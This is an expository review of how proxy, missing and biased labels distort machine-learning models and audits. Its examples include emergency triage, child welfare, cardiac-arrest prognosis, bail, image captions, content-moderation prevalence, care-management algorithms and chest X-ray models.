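De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on data from real emergency patients, but simulated the patients' needs and the experts' decisions. A patient needed priority if they would be hospitalised, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome was hospitalisation alone. The 20 simulated experts judged most patients well and did badly only with younger, pain-free patients who would be hospitalised. A model trained on recorded outcomes predicted true need with an AUROC of 0.80, and training on the combined labels raised this to 0.86. Some gain was likely because the simulation gave the experts information missing from the recorded outcome.

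In further simulations, the experts were biased against women:

| Simulated bias | AUROC, recorded outcomes | AUROC, experts' decisions | AUROC, combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts screen out every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts screen out 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and screens them all out | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
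| Every expert screens out every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first three rows, the decisions about women either vary too much to pass the 95% rule or depend on one expert. In the last row, the bias passes every check because it looks the same as agreement based on knowledge. The method therefore protects best against partial neglect and fails when neglect is complete.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the expert labels change the gap between groups' selection rates, and treating a large change as a warning sign. In the last row, the gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points. But it also changed by 10 to 21 points in the other three rows, where the combined labels did not lower the AUROC. A moderate change is therefore hard to interpret, especially because better labels can also change how many people a model selects from each group.

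### Child-welfare calls

The real data were 46,544 calls to the Allegheny hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county used a predictive model. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models on placements, on the workers' decisions and on the combined labels. They then checked the models against two outcomes not used in training: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation, and whether the agency offered the family services.

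The model trained on placements found fewer of these cases among the highest-scoring quarter of investigated calls than the model trained on workers' decisions, but it was much better at predicting placements. A model trained on the combined labels did considerably better than the placement model on substantiation and services, and about as well on placements. This suggests that workers were responding to real risks that the placement model missed.

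However, the comparison covers only calls that workers had sent for investigation, so it can't test the labels the method gives to calls they consistently screened out. The investigators who decided which allegations were substantiated also work in the same system as the call workers, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared outlook.

The combined labels barely changed the racial make-up of the calls with the highest scores. Black children were involved in 50.0% of the top quarter of calls, compared with 48.8% under the placement model. Both figures are well above the 40.5% for all calls, and this check can't show how much of the difference reflects risk.

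### Estimating recovery after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors resuscitate them from cardiac arrest. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A model that counts this death as a failure to recover partly learns when doctors withdraw life support, and its pessimistic predictions could encourage them to do so again. Researchers call it "label indeterminacy" when a decision has made the true label impossible to observe, as it has here.

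*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients treated at one US hospital between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, 726 of whom regained consciousness and left hospital alive. The outcome was unknown for the other 1,429, because 867 had their life support withdrawn and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether they would recover.

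For an earlier study, clinicians read anonymised summaries of these 1,429 cases. They estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from "no chance" to more than 50%. Three to five clinicians assessed each patient.

The experts often disagreed about whether the chance was above 1%, a level that matters in decisions about life support. All of them put it at 1% or less for 518 patients (36%) and above 1% for 225 (16%). They were split over the remaining 686 (48%), so a single expert's answer for those patients would have depended on which expert the researchers asked. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because nobody can ever learn the right answer.

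Shen and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty that had two parts. The first measured errors on known outcomes, and the second measured the squared distance from the experts' average estimate for everyone else. By giving the second part more weight, they could make a network follow the experts more closely. They compared these networks with gradient boosting:

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
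|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Gradient boosting, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Gradient boosting, with experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUROC is nearly the same for all five models, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose between them. The last two columns rank the models in opposite orders. A developer who looked only at known outcomes would choose the first model, whose estimates for the other patients typically differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points.

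Using the experts' estimates need not reduce accuracy as much as the table suggests. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome would give a mean squared error of 0.218, so the last two networks did worse than a constant prediction. But Shen and colleagues had also counted each known poor outcome 8 or 32 times when training those networks, which lowers the predicted chance of recovery regardless of the experts' estimates. Gradient boosting without this extra weighting lost much less accuracy.

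Closeness to the experts' estimates is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned from them. A gradient-boosting model built on the assumption that none of the 1,429 patients could have recovered had an average distance of 0.140 from the estimates, compared with 0.164 for the model trained on the experts' averages. Most of the estimates were near zero, so a model can score well by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone, which is the error the estimates were meant to correct.

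The experts were probably right that these patients had worse prospects than those with known outcomes. Two-thirds of these patients were in the most severe category of coma, compared with 9% of the patients who recovered. But the experts' experience may come largely from hospitals where such patients die after doctors withdraw treatment, so they may all be too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe.

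### Five ways to label a jailed defendant

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined what happens without new expert estimates. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania bail cases from 2016 to 2020, in which about 3.8% of defendants missed court. Almost no one who was denied bail did so. Steging and Zbiegień tried five treatments of defendants whose detention hid the outcome:

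| Treatment | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded appearance in court | They would also have appeared if released |
| Enter them as having missed court | Detention correctly anticipated that they would not appear |
| Leave them out | They resemble the released defendants |
| Leave them out and use inverse-probability weights | The records contain everything that affected release |
| Copy the outcome of similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour |

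The choice among these treatments changed the predictions more than the choice among logistic regression and two decision-tree methods did. The weights were an exception, since using them made almost no difference compared with leaving the detained defendants out.

Performance on defendants with known outcomes was again little help in choosing a treatment. All 15 combinations of model and treatment scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A court could choose badly among the five treatments, which give some defendants very different risk scores, and see no sign of it in its test results.

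The second treatment, like the method of De-Arteaga and colleagues, turns past decisions into labels, but without checking whether other judges would have agreed. It also covers people who stayed in jail because they had not paid their bail, so a defendant too poor to pay would be recorded as someone who would have missed court. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two treatments as lower and upper bounds, not as serious estimates. They add that a defendant can't easily challenge a filled-in label, because nobody can prove what the defendant would have done if released.

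### What is in a picture and what people mention

Annotators who write captions leave things out for less weighty reasons, and the model that Misra and colleagues proposed in 2015 tries to allow for this. For each word, one part of a neural network estimates whether the thing is in the picture. Another estimates whether an annotator would mention it. The two parts combine as

P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned | present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned | absent).

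These probabilities depend on the picture. Suppose a photograph of a football match has a 90% chance of containing a fence. If annotators mention a fence 20% of the time when there is one, and never mention one that isn't there, the caption has an 18% chance of mentioning a fence. A caption without the word "fence" is therefore weak evidence that there is no fence, and the model can still predict one.

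Misra and colleagues trained only on captions, which constrain the two parts in combination but not each part separately. Weng and Engelhard described the same problem for diagnoses. For the first half of training, Misra and colleagues fixed the second part as if annotators mentioned everything present and nothing else, then let it change. Each part therefore starts in its intended role but may not stay in it.

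They trained the network on about 80,000 images from MS-COCO and checked its predictions for 73 kinds of object against a full inventory. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when images that contain an object rank above those that don't. It rose from 63.7 with an ordinary model to 66.8, while training on the inventory gave 76.3. The method thus achieved about a quarter of the improvement that complete labels gave. Most of that gain was present before the two parts were separated at the end, since the network's predictions of what people would *mention* scored 66.5 on the same test.

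On photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, the score for predicting users' tags roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2. Because the score was measured against the users' own tags, it doesn't show that the network got better at recognising what was in the photographs.

In another comparison, Misra and colleagues scored models on predicting 1,000 caption words. A model that gave each word a fixed chance of being mentioned scored 34.3, barely above the ordinary model's 34.0. Letting that chance depend on the picture raised the score to 36.3. A constant detection rate was too simple for captions, as it was for diagnoses in UK Biobank.

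### A benchmark that marks correct answers wrong

Missing mentions also affect the tests for comparing models. In one MS-COCO test, a model must match captions with images, and only one image counts as correct for each caption. A caption about a man swinging a tennis racket therefore counts as wrong for every other tennis photograph it fits.

In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for the missing matches. People could not check all 125 million pairs in the test set, so the researchers took the top five matches from each of five models for about 1,260 images and 1,330 captions. Paid workers judged 43,200 of these pairs and accepted about half. After the researchers added matches from an earlier project, the captions had 8.5 times as many correct images as in the original test, and the images had 3.6 times as many correct captions.

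They then ranked 25 models on the old and new tests. The rank correlation was 0.47, which means about a quarter of model pairs switched order. The corrected labels account for only part of this change, because the new ranking also used a different measure, which rewards a model for finding many correct matches instead of only getting its first answer right. When both tests scored only the first answer, the correlation was 0.72, and about one pair in seven switched order.

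The five models that proposed the candidates may also have had an advantage. Two of them rose sharply under the new measure, VSRN from 11th to second and PCME from 14th to third. CLIP also proposed candidates but stayed near the bottom, so proposing them did not guarantee a high rank. A correct match that none of the five models ranked highly could still count as wrong. Chun and colleagues found that choosing a different model to propose candidates could change the rankings, and they used five dissimilar models to reduce this bias.

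Misra and colleagues broke omissions down by the kind and size of the object, and Chun and colleagues counted missing matches per image and per caption. Neither result shows whether annotators leave out more in pictures of some groups or regions than others. Testing this would require a full inventory of what appears in images from several regions, with captions by the same annotators.

### Measuring rare violations with a language model

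A social media platform that relies on user reports to find harmful posts misses the ones nobody reports, including posts that people deliberately seek out. Random sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports. It used to be slow because people had to label every post in the sample, but language models can now do most of the labeling.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of all views go to posts that break a given policy. Each day the system draws a random sample in which widely viewed and risky-looking posts have a higher chance of selection, then weights each post by the inverse of that chance. Even posts without a risk score can be selected, so the design ensures overlap, meaning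 that every post has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, using risk scores made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

A language model then labels the sample according to the written policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Its accuracy came within about 3% of human reviewers'. That sounds reassuring, but a small rate of false alarms can still ruin the estimate for a rare category. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the language model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

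| | Views | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not violating | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

More than half of the flagged views are false alarms, and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Missing a tenth of the violations matters much less, because it lowers the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the language model mainly to avoid false alarms.

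If r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless views that it flags, the measured rate equals r × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which flagged posts are false alarms. If a developer trained a model on these labels, about half of the positive examples would still be wrong.

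The result is also very sensitive to f. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless views, they should find about 10 false alarms, but they could easily find 5 or 15. The corrected rate would be about 0.16% with 5 false alarms, about 0.04% with 15, and below zero with 20. A rare category therefore needs a lot of human checking even if a language model does all the routine labelling.

Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of that rate. They estimate r and f by sending part of the daily random sample to human reviewers. A separate set of examples chosen for convenience could give the wrong error rates, because the language model may make more mistakes on the posts that people see most.

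### When the reviewers miss the same things

The correction also assumes that the human reviewers are right. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 violating views involve coded insults that neither the language model nor the reviewers recognise. The language model catches 540 of the other 600 and raises the same 999 false alarms. The reviewers recognise only those 600 violations, so they conclude that it catches 90% of them. The measured rate is 0.154%, and the correction lowers it to 0.06%, the rate the reviewers themselves would have reported, although the true rate is still 0.1%.

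If most of the coded insults were in one language, the regional breakdown could make the places where people speak it look unusually safe. Random selection ensures that someone looks at the posts, but that person may not recognise the insults.

Dobi and colleagues treat the labels of Pinterest's policy specialists as the truth, so their checks would not reveal a blind spot that the specialists share with the language model. They are most suspicious of sudden rises in the measured rate, because false alarms push it up, but a kind of violation that nobody recognises causes no rise. A content policy has no independent measurement that could correct the specialists, as a blood test can correct a doctor who saw no reason to order one. To find the other 400 views, Pinterest would need reviewers with different knowledge, such as people who speak the language and know the insults.

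## Audits of systems trained on proxy and biased labels

People can use a product every day without noticing that it has blind spots of this kind. Auditors look for them by comparing the product's scores with a measure that was not used to train it.

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools, with data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors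 to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, but at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher than White patients with the same score. These measurements are a useful check on the count of conditions, which comes from recorded diagnoses and may leave out more illness in one group than in the other.

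### Cost as a label for need

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

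Cost, however, measures the care people receive. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute. Whatever the cause, a group that receives less care for the same illness will be sicker than another group with the same predicted cost.

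The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
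| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible and the models trained on them perform fairly similarly, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. As with the knee X-rays and patients' reported pain, changing the label made a large difference without a new modelling technique.

The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, is larger. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the original algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that without the bias they would have made up 46.5%. The calculation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, and it never added sicker White patients whom the algorithm had missed. The 46.5% shows how unequal the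 original selection was, but the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

### What doctors and the manufacturer did

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected for bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias. A simulation of the algorithm alone would have had to assume how doctors respond to a score, so it could not have shown this.

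The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the new label was partly a prediction of health and the test was a count of chronic conditions. The result also doesn't show that anyone's health improved.

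When the paper came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version of the algorithm. The paper did not name the algorithm or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the top US health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment.

### A stroke model that learns who sees a doctor

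Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had described a related problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), which points out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly. Their example is a model that predicts which emergency patients will soon have a stroke. Some of its strongest predictors make medical sense, such as an earlier stroke or heart disease. Others are an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis, none of which is an obvious cause of stroke.

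In each of these cases, the patient saw a doctor. A stroke enters the records only if the person seeks care, a doctor suspects a stroke, and someone records the diagnosis. People who go to a doctor with sinusitis are probably also more likely to go with a numb arm. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people have a stroke, whether or not they see doctors often. If the records contain 18 of the 20 strokes among frequent visitors and 10 of the 20 among everyone else, a model trained on them would put the risk at 1.8% for frequent visitors and 1% for the rest. A hospital that used these scores would give extra attention to the people who already see doctors often.

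An odd predictor is only a clue that strokes went unrecorded. Colonoscopies, for example, could predict strokes because older people have more of both. The predictor can't show how many strokes are missing, but spotting it takes little work and gives a developer reason to check the labels before anyone has arranged a proper audit.

### When a better predictor of arrest is worse for predicting crime

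*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy label, an input that improves predictions of the proxy can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Giving a model every available input, as developers often do on the theory that useless ones do no harm, can therefore make it less accurate.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest as a proxy for offending, and they cite evidence that the two can diverge. In one study, researchers used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people sped. After adjusting for this, they still found that police issued speeding tickets at different rates across neighbourhoods.

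Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people. In each, 200 people commit a crime every year and the others never do. Each year, police arrest 60% of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the other. These are next year's outcomes for people with no arrest so far:

| No previous arrest | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 880 | 960 |
| Will offend | 80 (9.1%) | 160 (16.7%) |
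| Will be arrested | 48 (5.5%) | 32 (3.3%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone doesn't offend where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to offend than those in the other neighbourhood, but they are still more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as an input wrongly ranks them as more likely to offend. Its mean squared error in predicting crime is 0.135, compared with 0.131 for a model that uses only whether someone has been arrested before. The model that uses neighbourhood does predict arrests more accurately.

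The general condition compares people who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among them, the extra input is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. The same holds if the input is related to the proxy but unrelated to the truth. This simple version assumes that the input shifts the prediction by the same amount for everyone. The more general theorem is

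error with the input − error without it = V − 2C.

Both errors are mean squared errors against the true outcome. V is how much the input spreads out the predictions among people who are otherwise alike, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the truth. The input does harm if C is zero or negative, and it can do harm when C is positive but less than half of V, so the rule about opposite signs misses some harmful inputs. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra inputs generally help, in line with the usual advice.

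The neighbourhood can still be useful information, however. If an analyst knew that police caught 60% of offenders in one place and 20% in the other, they could divide the arrest rates by these figures to recover the true rates of 9.1% and 16.7%. Leaving the neighbourhood out is a second-best remedy when the detection rates are unknown. The model still uses the record of past arrests, which heavy policing also lengthens, so past patrols can influence later ones, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

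Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and a second also took into account whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody has a record of all the crimes these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated them, varying how strongly arrest in such an area was related to offending among people of the same age and arrest record. The choice of model depends on the strength of that relationship, which cannot be estimated from arrest data.

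The hospital audit avoided this difficulty because blood tests provided a second measure of patients' health. Crime has no such measure, so a simulation is the only way to calculate how far each model is from the truth. A simulation can show that an extra input would do harm under stated conditions, but researchers would need outside evidence, like the phone data on speeding, to learn whether a real county meets those conditions.

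### When the missing records are inputs

Gaps in the inputs can produce unfair scores even if every label is correct. US government agencies can often see medical claims for people on Medicaid or Medicare, but not for people with private insurance. A count of past mental-health treatments is then zero for a privately insured parent, whether or not they had treatment. Virginia Eubanks made this criticism of Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool, arguing that it "unfairly targets low-income families" because it relies on data about families who use public services.

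Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse the problem mathematically. In an invented example, 20 of 100 publicly insured families and 20 of 100 privately insured families include a parent who had treatment. The true risk is 30% for those families and 10% for the others. The agency sees only the treatments that public insurance paid for.

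| Families | True risk | Risk predicted from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, treatment | 30% | 30% |
| Public insurance, no treatment | 10% | 12.2% |
| Private insurance, treatment | 30% | 12.2% |
| Private insurance, no treatment | 10% | 12.2% |

If the agency investigates every family with a predicted risk above 20%, it will investigate 20 publicly insured families and no privately insured ones, although the groups are equally risky. The missing inputs also distort what the model learns. Treatment appears to raise the risk by 17.8 percentage points instead of 20, because some families with no recorded treatment did receive it. Akpinar and colleagues prove that in a linear model, if a feature has the same distribution in both groups, under-reporting it always moves its estimated effect towards zero, and more under-reporting moves it further.

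Correcting the estimated effect would not correct the scores, because the privately insured parent's record would still be zero. In some of the experiments, using the true effects led to less fair results than using the distorted ones. Standard methods for missing data don't help much either, because they work only when the missing values can be identified.

Missing labels make the group that gets less attention from doctors or officials look safer than it is. Missing inputs can make better-off families look safer, so poorer families face more of the investigations. In theory, under-reporting can also narrow the gap between groups, but it usually widened the gap in the real data that Akpinar and colleagues examined. Their corrections had some success in reducing it.

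### The dispute over chest X-rays

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that models for reading chest X-rays were more likely to call patients with a recorded finding healthy if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, these patients might wait longer for treatment.

Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the groups also differ in how common disease is and in how good the labels are, which makes the finding hard to interpret. If a disease is rarer in one group, a model may reasonably give that group lower scores, and a single cut-off will then miss more of its cases. If the disease only looks rarer because reports leave it out more often, the scores would also be lower, but because the model has learned the omissions.

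*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chest X-ray models rank patients less accurately in some groups or only apply an unsuitable cut-off. It compared 117 models, covering 13 findings and nine ways of turning an image into numbers. Each model used one cut-off for everybody, chosen to catch 80% of recorded positives in a separate set of images. Race data were available at two US hospitals.

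| | MIMIC-CXR hospital | CheXpert hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients from all the hospitals, 40 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, presumably because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. Retraining is unlikely to remove the gaps in false alarms, since they found gaps of similar size in models built on racially balanced images and even in those that used a network with random weights. They suggest that developers look at the cut-off for each group before retraining.

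Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the MIMIC-CXR hospital, the typical model caught 50% of recorded findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. This fits the 2021 report, although across all ages, neither hospital had a statistically significant racial difference in missed findings. The samples were also too small to rule out differences in ranking. At MIMIC-CXR, the median gap in AUROC was 0.060, and a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant.

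### Why the same labels cannot settle it

Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the X-ray's label did not mention it. Reports can omit a lot, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for enlarged hearts. An invented audit shows how such omissions could mislead:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports that mention an enlarged heart | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 64 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
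| Reports that don't mention one | 920 | 950 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 106 (11.5%) | 130 (13.7%) |

If the reports are complete, enlarged hearts are rarer in B, and the model raises more false alarms there. But it is also possible that 100 people in each group have an enlarged heart, and the reports leave out 20 of them in A and 50 in B. If the model then catches 80% of the enlarged hearts in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the other X-rays, it produces the same table, but 40 of the 130 "false alarms" in B are real cases.

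A hospital that raised the cut-off for B to equalise the false positive rates would be right in the first case. In the second, it would miss more disease in the group whose reports were already less complete. More X-rays with the same kind of label would not help the hospital tell which case it faced. It could have radiologists re-read a random sample of images from each group, including images that the model did not flag, or compare the images with more accurate scans of the same patients.

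There is a little evidence on whether label errors differ between patient groups. An earlier study checked the label "no finding" in a chest X-ray dataset and found that errors did not vary significantly by race or sex, though they were more common in patients over 80. This makes large racial differences in the quality of that label less likely, but reports may still omit particular findings, such as an enlarged heart, more often for some groups.

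### A tool that recommends more data or another label

A developer who finds a gap between groups has to decide whether to collect more data or change the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool meant to help with that choice. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It measures how quickly the reconstruction improves as the sample grows to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn what patients with a given label look like.

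The tool makes this estimate for each group and each candidate label. If the estimates for two groups differ a lot, the label may correspond to different kinds of patients in each, so the tool favours the label with the smallest difference. It then pools the groups. If the pooled data are harder to learn than the groups on their own, it recommends collecting more data from the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, it recommends collecting balanced data.

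Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the care-management data, using only 1,024 patients, a small fraction of the total. With total cost as the label, the model needed about 1.4 times as many examples for high-risk patients of one racial group as for those of the other. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no significant difference. AEquity therefore selected chronic conditions, but the 2019 audit had already favoured that label, so the answer was known before the test.

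On chest X-rays, data collection guided by AEquity reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. Some of these reductions did not help Black patients. For consolidation, a sign of fluid or other material in the lung, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and barely changed for White patients. Gulamali and colleagues did not test the X-ray labels for bias because they had no better labels for comparison.

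AEquity does not use the true outcome, so it is limited in what it can show about labels. If doctors recorded only a random half of the ill patients in one group, those patients would look like the ones they missed, so the tool should detect almost nothing. It can also find a difference between groups when the labels are correct. In a US health survey, it selected death within five years over death within one year as a label because the racial groups differed less on five-year deaths. But deaths within a year are not mislabelled, and a developer who switches to five years is predicting a different outcome. The tool is better suited to deciding which labels to investigate first than to certifying one as fair.

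### What dataset makers should write down

Much of this auditing would be easier if datasets came with an account of how their labels arose. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents 29 consensus recommendations from the international STANDING Together programme. The first set asks the people who assemble health datasets to document who is in the data and what its limitations are, and the second asks developers to use that information to look for and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them voted on drafts. The recommendations represent informed agreement about good practice, but nobody has yet shown by experiment that following them leads to fairer models.

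The recommendations treat missing information about a dataset's limitations as a limitation. Where labels depend on testing, the meaning of a zero is the most useful thing to document. An analyst can estimate testing rates if the file distinguishes a negative test from no test, and the missing-at-random assumption is easier to judge if the file also gives the reason for each test. For chest X-rays, separate codes for "absent" and "not mentioned" would let a developer treat unmentioned findings as unknown, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, instead of accepting someone else's decision to call them negative.
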